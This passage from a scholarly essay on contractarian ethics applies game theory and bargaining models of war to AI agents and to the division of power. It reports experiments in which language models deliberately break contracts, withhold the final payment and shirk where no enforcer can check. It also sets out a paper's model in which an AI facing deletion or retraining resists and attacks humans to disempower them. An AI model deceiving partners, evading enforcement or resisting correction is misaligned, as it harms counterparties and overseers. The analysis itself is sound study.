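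The proposer therefore takes the whole gain, so enforcement removes the temptation to cheat but leaves the problem of how to divide what cooperation produces. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a signing fee of 1 to the contract. It would then lose nothing, while its partner would lose 2, the same as without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues call this outcome unfair and suggest limiting the transfers, though this might reduce the total payoff. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve the problem, because an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by refusing someone else's, which can also reduce the total.

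The researchers also trained groups of two, four and eight learning agents on five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of every size reached the best total. In the apple game with four or eight agents, ordinary training did much worse, apparently because the agents had trouble learning what a contract would be worth to them. The agents did better when they first practised under randomly chosen contracts and only then learned which to propose and accept.

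### What a voluntary contract can achieve

A high total may still leave someone with very little. Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, asked whether voluntary contracts could serve other moral aims, such as making the worst-off party as well off as possible. They define a social contract as a change to a game's payoffs that meets three requirements:

1. Self-interested agents in the changed game reach an outcome that is as good, by the chosen aim, as the best outcome of the original game.
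2. The contract only redistributes what the game produces and adds nothing from outside.
3. Every agent expects to do at least as well in the changed game as in the original.

If the aim is the highest total payoff, they prove that such a contract exists for any game. The neighbours, for example, get 1 each if both raid and 6 in total if neither does, a surplus of 4. The contract gives each of them 1 plus half of the surplus, which makes 3. It divides the total from every other outcome in the same proportions, so a neighbour who raids alone gets 2.5 instead of 5. That is less than the 3 from peace, so both hold back. In some larger games this division could leave a second, worse equilibrium, but heavier fines would remove it, which the contract can impose because it may reduce the total payoff but not increase it.

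Other aims can fail completely. Suppose the marsh-keeper alone decides how to use the river, and she has two options. The first is worth 9 to her and 1 to the lexicographer, and the second is worth 4 to each. The second is better for the worst-off party, but she will choose the first. No contract can change this, because the total is at most 10 and she would sign only if she got at least 9, leaving him no more than 1. Davoust and Rovatsos prove that there is a game like this for any aim that sometimes favours a smaller total.

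A contract can still help when selfish play lowers the total payoff. If the marsh-keeper had a third option, worth 9.1 to her and 0.8 to him, she would take it. A contract could then restore the total of 10 and give him the extra 0.1, but his 0.9 would still be far short of 4. Davoust and Rovatsos prove that the improvement can be arbitrarily small compared with what the moral aim would require. A contractarian would expect this, because a contract that everyone has reason to sign can share out only the gains from signing it, so it can't do much for a party who started in a poor position.

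Even the positive result holds only if the agents all know how they would play without a contract, since otherwise they may each overestimate their prospects and ask for more than the surplus can cover. It also requires that either everyone joins or nobody does, and that utility is transferable, meaning that one party can hand some of it to another, as with money. Christoffersen and colleagues also assume transferability when they let agents transfer reward. The assumption may be roughly true of two firms that care only about profit, but the marsh-keeper cannot hand over her satisfaction with the herons. She can compensate the lexicographer with timber, but unless both value timber at a steady rate, they have no agreed measure of the total that the contract is supposed to maximize.

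### Contracts that agents write themselves

In both of these studies, researchers designed the contracts or limited the agents to a narrow range of terms. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let language models negotiate their own. Two players cross a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so on many boards at least one of them needs the other's chips. Each player tries to maximize its own score. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. Each of six models released in 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

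Without a contract, the players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to do so. On average they failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises, in some cases because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

In one version of the game, the players first negotiated which squares they would supply chips for, and a program then transferred the chips. A player who could not supply a promised chip scored nothing. These contracts raised the average joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

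Agreements in ordinary language worked less well, even though another model read the negotiation before each move and enforced the terms as it understood them. On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 46 per cent of the time with these agreements, 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with the automatic ones. Most contracts didn't cover every chip the players needed, and players with an ordinary-language agreement made fewer trades for the missing chips, often because they thought the agreement already covered them.

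On the half of the boards where one player could reach the goal alone, the automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. A contractarian would expect the stronger player to demand a share of the gain. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot the better terms and routes that their stronger position allowed. If so, the weaker players gained because their partners bargained poorly. When the contracts transferred points instead of chips, the terms were often one-sided, with only one player due to receive anything on 39 per cent of the unequal boards. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured an average net gain of 7.4 points. Even these players were stronger only because they could do without help, since the rules gave them no way to seize the other player's chips.

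### Contracts that nobody enforces

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on contracts with no enforcer. Models acting as a customer and a caterer agree on deliveries and payments in ordinary language, then carry out the contract over eleven weeks in which ingredient prices may change and stock may spoil. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 15 per cent of the contracts did not benefit both sides, mostly because the models handled uncertainty badly. When prices and supplies varied most, as few as three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

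To test whether the models would keep a contract, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts and had them play 4,860 games against programs with fixed strategies. The models were instructed simply to maximize their utility. One program kept its side until the other party broke the terms, and then stopped dealing. The models cheated this cooperative program in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role.

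GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a customer, had the highest figure. It typically withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived, when the caterer had nothing left to withhold. It ended up about 6 per cent better off than a program that paid in full.

The models broke easy contracts about as consistently as difficult ones, so the difficulty of the terms does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94 per cent of the customers' breaches and about 56 per cent of the caterers' as deliberate. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break the terms first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The models then earned less, and with both additions the caterers did considerably worse than the rule-keeping program.

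Under the plain instruction, the models acted much like straightforward maximizers. This doesn't refute Gauthier, because the contracts in these games were already in force and the partners were fixed programs that could not judge the models' character. A trustworthy disposition therefore could not win a model better terms. But these agents could negotiate a contract and follow its terms for weeks, and many still broke it when they stood to gain. That gives reason to doubt that capable agents will keep agreements just because they understand what agreements are for.

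### Terms that no contract can name

An enforcer could have made GPT-5.6 Sol hand over the final payment, because it is easy to check whether a payment has arrived. Other terms are harder to check. Suppose the neighbours maintain a dyke together, and the enforcer can see whether each of them turns up but not how hard they work. Working hard takes effort worth 2 to the worker and brings each neighbour, including the worker, a benefit of 1.5. If both work hard, each gains 1. But whatever the other does, each saves 2 and loses only 1.5 by slacking. A fine for staying at home doesn't prevent this, because a neighbour can turn up and still slack.

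Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out something that matters. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) give a general account of the problem. If an enforcer can't tell two situations apart, the contract has to apply the same rule to both, and that rule will be wrong in at least one of them if the best conduct differs. They prove that, under a further condition, every scheme of fines, rewards and restrictions leaves self-interested agents short of the best total outcome.

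The proof depends mostly on the further condition that, whatever scheme the designer chooses, there will be some situations in which the best conduct is not an equilibrium. The shortfall follows almost immediately from this condition, so the theorem matters only as far as the condition is realistic. Huang and colleagues accept that the condition fails if a contract can cover every contingency or attach unlimited rewards to the right outcome, but they argue that real contracts can rarely do either. This is plausible for complicated dealings, but less so for the basic ban on raiding, where a breach is often obvious.

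Their remedy is to make the agents prosocial, meaning that each adds to its own payoff some multiple of everyone's total payoff. Working hard on the dyke lowers the worker's own payoff by 0.5 overall and raises the total by 1, so a neighbour who gives the total a weight of more than 0.5 will work hard even if nobody can check.

The experiments tested the idea on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B, in 27,000 one-off games and 900 longer ones. The table gives the models' average efficiency scores, out of 100, in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort.

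| Instruction to the models | No contract | Unenforced contract in words | Contract enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximize the group's payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Enforcement helped the selfish models, but they mostly cooperated where their behavior could be checked under the contract and saved effort elsewhere. In a version of the game without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial models under enforced contracts fell from 60 points to 16, which was not statistically significant.

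The middle row is harder to explain. Models with neither instruction did about as well under a contract they knew nobody would enforce as under one enforced by code. They can't have been very prosocial to begin with, since they scored only 9.2 without a contract. Making an agreement seems to have changed their behaviour even though it changed none of their payoffs. This might reflect the disposition Gauthier hoped for or a habit picked up from human writing about promises, and the scores are consistent with either.

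In the longer games, the agents fished from a shared pond. The code reduced any excessive catch to the agreed limit, but selfish agents still tried to exceed it in 28.2 per cent of rounds. Unenforced agreements raised the agents' total gains, but enforced contracts did not, and they lowered total gains when the pond's regrowth was predictable. The agents had set the limits too low, and they renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of the rounds in which a contract was clearly inefficient. Binding terms therefore help only if the parties can write good ones or correct bad ones.

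Prosocial agents are an awkward solution for a contractarian because they care about everyone's payoffs, while the contractarian argument was supposed to work for parties who take no interest in one another's interests. Selfish agents can also exploit them, so Huang and colleagues want ways to certify that an agent is prosocial before others deal with it. Certification might give an agent that cared only about its own goal a reason to become prosocial, but it would have the same difficulty proving its character as a constrained maximizer does.

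### Who holds the sword

Each enforced contract in these experiments relies on something that the agents cannot alter. In the games designed by Christoffersen and colleagues, the contract changes the rewards directly, so agents cannot break it. A program moves the chips on the board, and another reduces the catch from the pond. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system that holds even malicious agents to agreed terms, but a third party that both sides trust has to run it.

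The experiments therefore provide evidence about how self-interested agents behave under an existing power they can't resist. Such agents often accept enforcement and benefit from it, but they also look for what the enforcer can't detect. The experiments give no evidence on whether an agent would submit to an enforcer it could defeat.

Hobbes's sovereign has only the strength of the people who obey him, so Hobbes could not assume an outside power to enforce the contract. The simulation in *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) is closer to his account. Its language-model agents rob one another under scarcity at first, and the state of nature ends only when all of them obey a single sovereign, directly or through a chain of superiors. The economist Robert Gibbons treats the ruler as another player with his own payoffs, so keeping the contract must be in the ruler's interest too. Davoust and Rovatsos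 think software could enforce short-lived agreements without a ruler. No ruler would then be tempted to break the contract, but the software would still have to resist the parties' attempts to subvert it.

Suppose the neighbours' contract makes a raider pay the victim 3, and the marsh-keeper can sometimes drive off the collector without losing anything. If the collector succeeds with probability *c*, raiding a peaceful neighbour brings her 5 − 3*c* on average, compared with 3 for holding back. She has reason to keep the peace only if *c* is more than two-thirds. A fine of 20 would restrain her as long as the collector succeeded more than one time in ten, but no fine would be large enough if she could always drive him off.

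## What changes when one party is stronger

Hobbes did not expect one person to always be able to defeat another. In *Leviathan*, before he describes the quarrels of the state of nature, he argues that people are roughly equal. One man may be visibly stronger than another, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Hobbes thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience, and people who spend equal time on the same things gain equal experience of them.

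This equality helps to start the quarrels, since people of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want. It also affects the terms of peace. One of Hobbes's laws of nature requires people to acknowledge one another as equals. He adds that they should do so even if nature has made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. Here his argument depends on people's beliefs about their strength, whether or not those beliefs are true.

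In a later chapter, on God's right to rule, Hobbes explains that people set up a sovereign only because none of them could rule all the others by force. A man with irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes bases God's authority on this kind of power, so his theory allows for a ruler who never needed anyone's agreement.

### Creatures who cannot retaliate

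David Hume describes the same relationship from the stronger party's side in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never, however badly we provoked them, "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. They could own no property, because they would keep their things only as long as we allowed it. In his view, a society requires some degree of equality, so this relationship wouldn't count as one.

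Hume's creatures are rational, so they could presumably understand a rule and keep a promise. They fall outside justice only because they can't make anyone pay for wronging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Contractarianism* entry describes the general requirement, which is that a party to the contract must be able to add to what cooperation produces, or at least to threaten its stability. Hume's creatures might be useful servants, but their masters could command the service and would not need to bargain for it. (Many philosophers find it unacceptable to exclude the weak on this ground, an objection that a later section takes up.)

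Hume's real examples are less clear-cut than his imaginary one. He thinks we plainly stand in this relation to animals. Europeans were tempted to imagine they stood in it to the Indians, and threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them. Men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery. Hume thinks men have the bodily strength to keep this up as long as they stay united, but women can usually break up the alliance. So a group may overestimate its dominance, and any dominance it has lasts only while its members stay united.

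### Dividing a prize under the threat of war

Most unequal parties fall somewhere between the extremes of Hobbes's equals and Hume's powerless creatures. The political scientist James Fearon developed a model that covers the whole range. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why rational states ever fight, since both sides lose something in a war and could avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand on whatever the war would have settled.

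Suppose A and B both want a prize, and each values the whole prize at 1 and every part of it equally. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and fighting reduces A's payoff by *c*<sub>A</sub> and B's by *c*<sub>B</sub>.

1. A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting, so it prefers any agreement that gives it a larger share than that.
2. B wins with probability 1 − *p*, so it can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>.
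3. If A's share is *x*, B gets 1 − *x*. B prefers this to fighting as long as *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.
4. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

As long as fighting costs something, there is at least one agreement that both sides prefer to war. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

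A is now the marsh-keeper behind her walls, B is the lexicographer, and the prize is the whole valley. The table shows what happens as A gets stronger.

| Her chance of winning | Her cost | His cost | Her share under an agreement | The most he can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.93 to 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

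Agreement is still possible in the third row, but he gets at most 0.07. He can expect −0.15 from a war, which is worse than giving up the whole valley, so he would accept any terms. Two bargaining solutions, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both split the valley equally in the first row. In the third, Nash's rule gives her all of it, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule leaves him with less than 0.02.

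The most the weaker party can get is 1 − *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>, which is its chance of winning plus the cost it can impose on the stronger party. Its own losses don't affect this limit, so the harm a war would do to the lexicographer gives him a reason to accept less but gives the marsh-keeper no reason to offer more. Pride can't get him more than the limit either. If he would rather die than accept less than 0.05, and she knows it, she may offer him 0.05, but he can't get 0.08 however proud he is.

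Diverse goals can protect the lexicographer, however. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize, so a party with little to gain from winning has a high cost. Suppose a war would cost the marsh-keeper two cartloads of timber. If the valley is worth 100 cartloads to her, her cost is 0.02 and the lexicographer can get at most 0.07 of the valley. If she has marshes elsewhere and the valley is worth only ten cartloads to her, her cost is 0.2 and he can get up to 0.25, even though her chance of winning hasn't changed. A strong neighbour who wants other things is much less dangerous than one who wants the same land. Diverse goals give less protection against a paperclip collector that can use every acre, because the valley is always worth a lot to it.

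A dominant agent can take what it wants from all the others combined with little loss or risk. In Fearon's model, its chance of winning is close to 1 and its expected losses from fighting are close to 0, so it has almost no reason to leave anyone anything. The others must be counted together because Hobbes's weak men can form alliances, and an alliance that raises their chance of winning raises the most they can get by the same amount. On this account, rough equality is a matter of degree. The weaker parties lose a little each time the stronger party gains strength, and the agreement does not suddenly collapse at any point.

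The model leaves out anything the stronger party can't take by force. If the lexicographer knows how to mend sluices and would do it badly if forced, he has more to offer than a share of the valley. The next section discusses how much this helps him.

### Lotteries and hidden strength

Some prizes can't be divided. If the neighbours both claim a single bridge, a share of 0.07 may mean nothing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this alone doesn't make war rational. The neighbours could draw lots with the same odds as the war, giving her a 95 per cent chance of the bridge and him a 5 per cent chance, without the damage of fighting.

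The problem arises if he wins the draw, because she then has no bridge and a war would still be worth 0.93 to her. Powell compares such a lottery to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of going to court only if the loser has to accept the result. Drawing lots, as Hobbes proposes, therefore doesn't settle the dispute if the loser can overturn the result.

The model also assumes that both sides agree about the odds. If each is sure of winning in Fearon's example, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 satisfies them both. Fearon argues that such disagreements can survive between rational parties because each knows things about its own forces that it has reason to hide. Just before their war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't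 convince Russia by saying its army was good, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked and won. A party that looks weaker than it is may therefore get worse terms than it would if its real strength were known, and may be unable to correct the mistake without fighting.

### When retaliation hardly hurts

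If the lexicographer threatens to retaliate forever after a raid, the threat deters the marsh-keeper only if she gives next season a weight of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − *P*), where *P* is her payoff from mutual raiding, as an earlier section showed. Walls raise *P* because his raids do her less harm, and this raises the minimum weight.

| Her payoff from mutual raiding | Least weight on next season for peace |
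|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 |

When she gets 2.8 a round from conflict, she has to be very patient to keep the peace. If she gives the next round a weight of 0.9, peace is worth 30 to her and raiding is worth 30.2, so she raids. If he can trace only half of her raids, the threshold weight for keeping the peace rises to about 0.95. At 3, his retaliation takes nothing from her, so it can't deter her if she discounts the future at all, and above 3 she prefers conflict to peace. His threshold doesn't rise, because her walls don't protect his stores, so repetition still restrains him after it stops restraining her.

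The threshold also assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. A good sheriff could keep the peace between them, but repeated dealings can't, however patient the gunslingers are, because whoever gets shot can't respond in the next round.

States face a milder version of this when attacking first improves their odds. Suppose two equally strong neighbours would each win 75 per cent of the wars they start and 25 per cent of the wars the other starts, and war costs each of them 0.2 of the valley's value. Each can then expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division of the valley gives both that much. Both would prefer an equal split to war, but neither can rely on the other to keep to it. In general, no peace holds without an enforcer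 if the advantage of attacking first (here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5) exceeds the two sides' combined costs (here 0.4).

This complicates Hobbes's argument that people are equal partly because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot, which relies on surprise. If anyone can kill anyone, everyone has a reason to want peace but also a reason to strike first. Fearon's arithmetic supports Hobbes's view that people need a sovereign as well as articles of peace. Two parties with equal weapons are not roughly equal in the sense contractarians need if either could safely destroy the other by moving first.

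Fearon doubts that the advantage of surprise often causes wars between states by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the bargaining range, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

### Promises from a party on the way up

So far we have assumed that the marsh-keeper's strength is fixed. If she is still building her walls, she and her neighbour face a further difficulty, because he can foresee what she will be able to do once they are finished. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement but one cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

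Suppose the valley yields 1 each season and both neighbours value each season's yield at 0.9 of the previous season's, so the yield over all seasons is worth 10. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the valley and leave the winner with the rest, which is worth 8. This season each neighbour has an even chance of winning, so a war is worth 4 to each. From next season on, one neighbour will be stronger and would win a war 95 per cent of the time.

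1. If the lexicographer fights now, he can expect 4.
2. If he waits, the most she can give him this season is the whole yield, which is 1.
3. From next season she can get 0.76 a season by fighting (95 per cent of 0.8), so she won't settle for less, and he can get at most 0.24.
4. Those later seasons are worth 2.16 to him now, so waiting brings him at most 3.16.

He does better by fighting now. If they could bind themselves to an equal split forever, each would have 5, but she can't make that promise believable. She may mean it today, but once the walls are up, she will be able to get 0.76 by force, and he will have no way to hold her to 0.5.

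Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> be what the rising party can secure by force and *M*<sub>2</sub> what the other party can secure, let *B* be the value of everything there is to divide, and let δ be the weight on next season. The parties are certain to fight if

δ*M*<sub>1</sub>(next season) − *M*<sub>1</sub>(now) > *B* − [*M*<sub>1</sub>(now) + *M*<sub>2</sub>(now)].

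The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side measures what a war would waste. For the neighbours, the left side is 0.9 × 7.6 − 4 = 2.84, and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2. According to Powell, bargaining breaks down in the same way in models of coups and prolonged civil wars, with factions in place of states.

The condition generously assumes that the rising party will take no more than she could get by fighting. The neighbours could then still keep the peace as long as her chance of winning rose no higher than 83 per cent. Fearon instead assumes that a newly strong party will demand everything the other would give up to avoid a war. The lexicographer should then attack if he expects her chance of winning to rise above about 58 per cent.

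The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If her chance of winning rose by only five percentage points a season, the lexicographer would never have to fight, even on Fearon's harsher assumption. She could give him 0.76 of the yield in the first season, while he was still dangerous, and less each season after that. Once her chance reached 95 per cent, he would still be left with only 0.04 a season.

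Fearon stresses that the two neighbours may understand each other's motives perfectly, and that neither has to be greedy or warlike. The declining party attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked. He illustrates this with the years before 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but no one could have stopped a stronger Russia from breaking that promise. Fearon thinks it was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

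Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements she has actually made. This could solve the problem if the lexicographer could be sure that the other party was a constrained maximizer and would remain one after gaining power. A hypothetical contract doesn't help, because the other party would no longer agree to an equal split after the walls go up. A contractarian who relies on hypothetical agreement therefore has to share the lexicographer's suspicions.

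She can also reassure him by staying weaker than she could be. If she stopped building when her chance of winning reached 55 per cent, she could keep the peace and expect 6 from it, compared with 4 from a war now. Fearon finds something similar in the old European practice of "compensation", by which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. Stopping early works only if he can check that she has stopped and would have time to react if she started again.

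Sometimes the terms of the peace cause the shift in power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for tiny islands that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In later work, Fearon showed that a series of small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the odds only slightly. The danger comes from a concession that changes the odds sharply all at once, such as a mountain pass. Powell calculated that if war would destroy a fifth of what the parties are fighting over, a concession has to improve the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points before patient parties are certain to fight over it. The neighbours should therefore worry more about who gets the ridge above both houses than about who gets the larger meadow.

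These models don't explain every war between unequal powers. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that the models predict rising states will keep the peace, since they will be stronger later. But Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War even though they were weak and rising beforehand.

### The cost of guarding against the weak

A stronger party may have to keep spending to deter a weaker one from attacking. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower, who seems to have thought that deterring the Soviet Union would work but worried that the cost of doing it indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting the war at the best available moment.

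Suppose the whole valley is worth 1 a season, the marsh-keeper would win a war 95 per cent of the time, and the war would destroy 5 per cent of the valley. Fighting is then worth about 0.9 a season to her, and if she wins she no longer needs guards. If guarding against the lexicographer uses up 0.15 a season, even a peace that gave her the whole valley would be worth only 0.85. She would therefore prefer war to any share he could offer, unless he could also prove that he was harmless.

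This complicates the earlier conclusion that any increase in the weaker party's ability to do harm benefits it. The lexicographer is protected if he can make an attack on him difficult or damaging, but if he can burn the stronger party's barns while she sleeps, she may have a reason to get rid of him. A wall or a hiding place would serve him better than a torch, and he might be safer with nothing than with only a torch.

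### Experiments with unequal power

Psychologists and economists have studied what people do when they have power over someone else, mostly by asking them to divide small sums of money. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a division and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the second player can't refuse. Parties who cared only about money would behave almost identically in the two games, because a responder would accept even the smallest possible amount, so the proposer would offer no more than that.

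Nelissen (2009), in *Take it or leave it*, reports that proposers in the ultimatum game usually offer close to half, and that responders often refuse offers below 30 per cent. A responder who turns down 20 per cent loses money to punish the proposer. Hume would recognise this as resentment whose effects the other side can feel, and it gives responders a power that purely self-interested players wouldn't have.

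Proposers might offer half because they want to be fair or because they fear a refusal. The economist Robert Forsythe and colleagues tested this in 1994 by having people play for the same sums in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the offer, and the dictator game, where they can't. People gave less when the other player couldn't refuse, so fairness alone doesn't explain the offers. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments found that dictators still gave away about 28 per cent on average, although more than a third gave nothing.

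The responder can destroy the whole sum in the ultimatum game and none of it in the dictator game. Ramzi Suleiman studied the cases in between in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (1996) by changing the effect of a refusal. When the responder refuses, both players still get the proposed shares, multiplied by a number from 0 (the ultimatum game) to 1 (the dictator game). Suppose the proposer keeps $7 of $10 and offers $3. If the number is 0.2, a refusal costs the proposer $5.60 and the responder $2.40. If it is 0.9, a refusal costs them 70 cents and 30 cents. A responder who wanted only money would accept in both cases, so standard game theory predicts no difference. Suleiman found that changing the number systematically changed what both players did and what they expected.

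*Less power or powerless* (2008), by Michel Handgraaf and colleagues, confirmed that offers in a modified ultimatum game fell as the balance of power moved towards the proposer. But when the responder had no power at all, offers rose again, so the wholly powerless did better than people with a little power. If people were generous only out of fear, offers should have kept falling and the powerless should have received the least. The psychologists Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt had already suggested in 2000 that being powerless can sometimes be an advantage.

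Handgraaf and colleagues trace the rise to a change in how proposers saw the situation. Proposers treat a responder with a little power as an opponent and work out the smallest offer that will be accepted. When the responder has no power, proposers no longer need to calculate and feel responsible for the other person. Self-interest can't explain this generosity, because a proposer who can't be refused loses money by giving more. The higher offers resemble the gentle treatment that Hume thought we would owe to creatures who could never resist us, which he attributed to humanity, not justice.

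Recipients with no power to refuse did better than those with a little, but full power to refuse is still the best protection in these games. Across the wider research, players give about a quarter of the money when the recipient can't refuse, and offer nearly half when the recipient has full power to do so.

It is also uncertain how much of the generosity comes from concern for the other player. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues ran a dictator game in which the dictator, much like the wearer of Gyges's ring, could act without anyone else finding out, including the experimenters. This treatment produced far more selfish offers than any of their others. They conclude that people share mostly because of what they think others expect of them, and only secondarily because they want equality for its own sake. If they are right,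 some of the generosity towards powerless players depends on being observed, and a dominant agent might not care what observers thought.

A contractarian can't build much on these findings. The participants were people who had grown up with norms about helping the helpless, and they played once, for small stakes, with power that an experimenter had given them for an hour. An agent that wants only herons or a dictionary has no reason to feel responsible for anybody. Handgraaf and colleagues also found that responders didn't expect proposers to treat them better if they had no power. Responders preferred more power to less, especially when less meant none. They were wrong about the proposers in the experiment, but their guess would have been the safer one about a stronger party whose motives they didn't know.

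## Reasons of self-interest for a stronger agent to keep the rules

A strong agent that feels no responsibility for its neighbours may still leave them alone because it is better off with them around. The marsh-keeper might want the lexicographer's work, or worry about how others would treat her if she robbed him. Most recent writing on such motives is about artificial agents, since they might one day become more powerful than everyone else. It gives four reasons for restraint: trade, the danger of setting a precedent, competition between strong powers, and dependence on others for protection and supplies.

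### Trade instead of war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from today's law, which treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. A company may delete or retrain a system whose goals it dislikes, and the police and courts will back the company. A capable system with such goals therefore has reason to resist, and to treat anyone who might help its owner as an enemy. In the paper's model, each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently.

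| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is the neighbours' prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack.

Humans are the stronger party at first, so they too need a reason to hold back. They could promise not to delete AI systems or change the systems' goals. In Salib and Goldstein's example, such a promise gives an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 and the humans who exploit it 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But a small change in the payoffs can ruin the arrangement. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have too little to divide, because it takes 4,000 to satisfy both. The promise is also hard to believe, because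 the humans give something up by keeping it and can withdraw it later.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Without an enforceable contract, such an exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma.

| What the buyer and seller do | Payoffs without a contract | Payoffs with a contract |
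|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one performs | 0 for that party, 5 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

A court can enforce a deal over a vaccine but not a promise never to start a war, because a party that broke that promise and won would leave no court to sue in. Small deals still discourage war indirectly, since the parties can repeat them for as long as both survive. If each round of trade brings each side 3, then 1,667 rounds bring each side 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack.

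| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that later payoffs count as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of rounds needed, but this is true only of very patient agents. If each side gives the next round a weight of 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 to it, so no number of rounds will match a successful attack. The weight has to be above 0.9994. If a round lasts a day, this means valuing next year's payoffs at about 80 per cent of today's, which isn't very demanding, but it is extremely demanding if a round lasts a year.

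Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with trade, since a party that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Like Hobbes's modest people, the two sides now need only assurance about each other. How much they need depends on the gains from trade. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each, a party should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If it is worth 14,000, a one-in-ten chance that the other will trade is enough.

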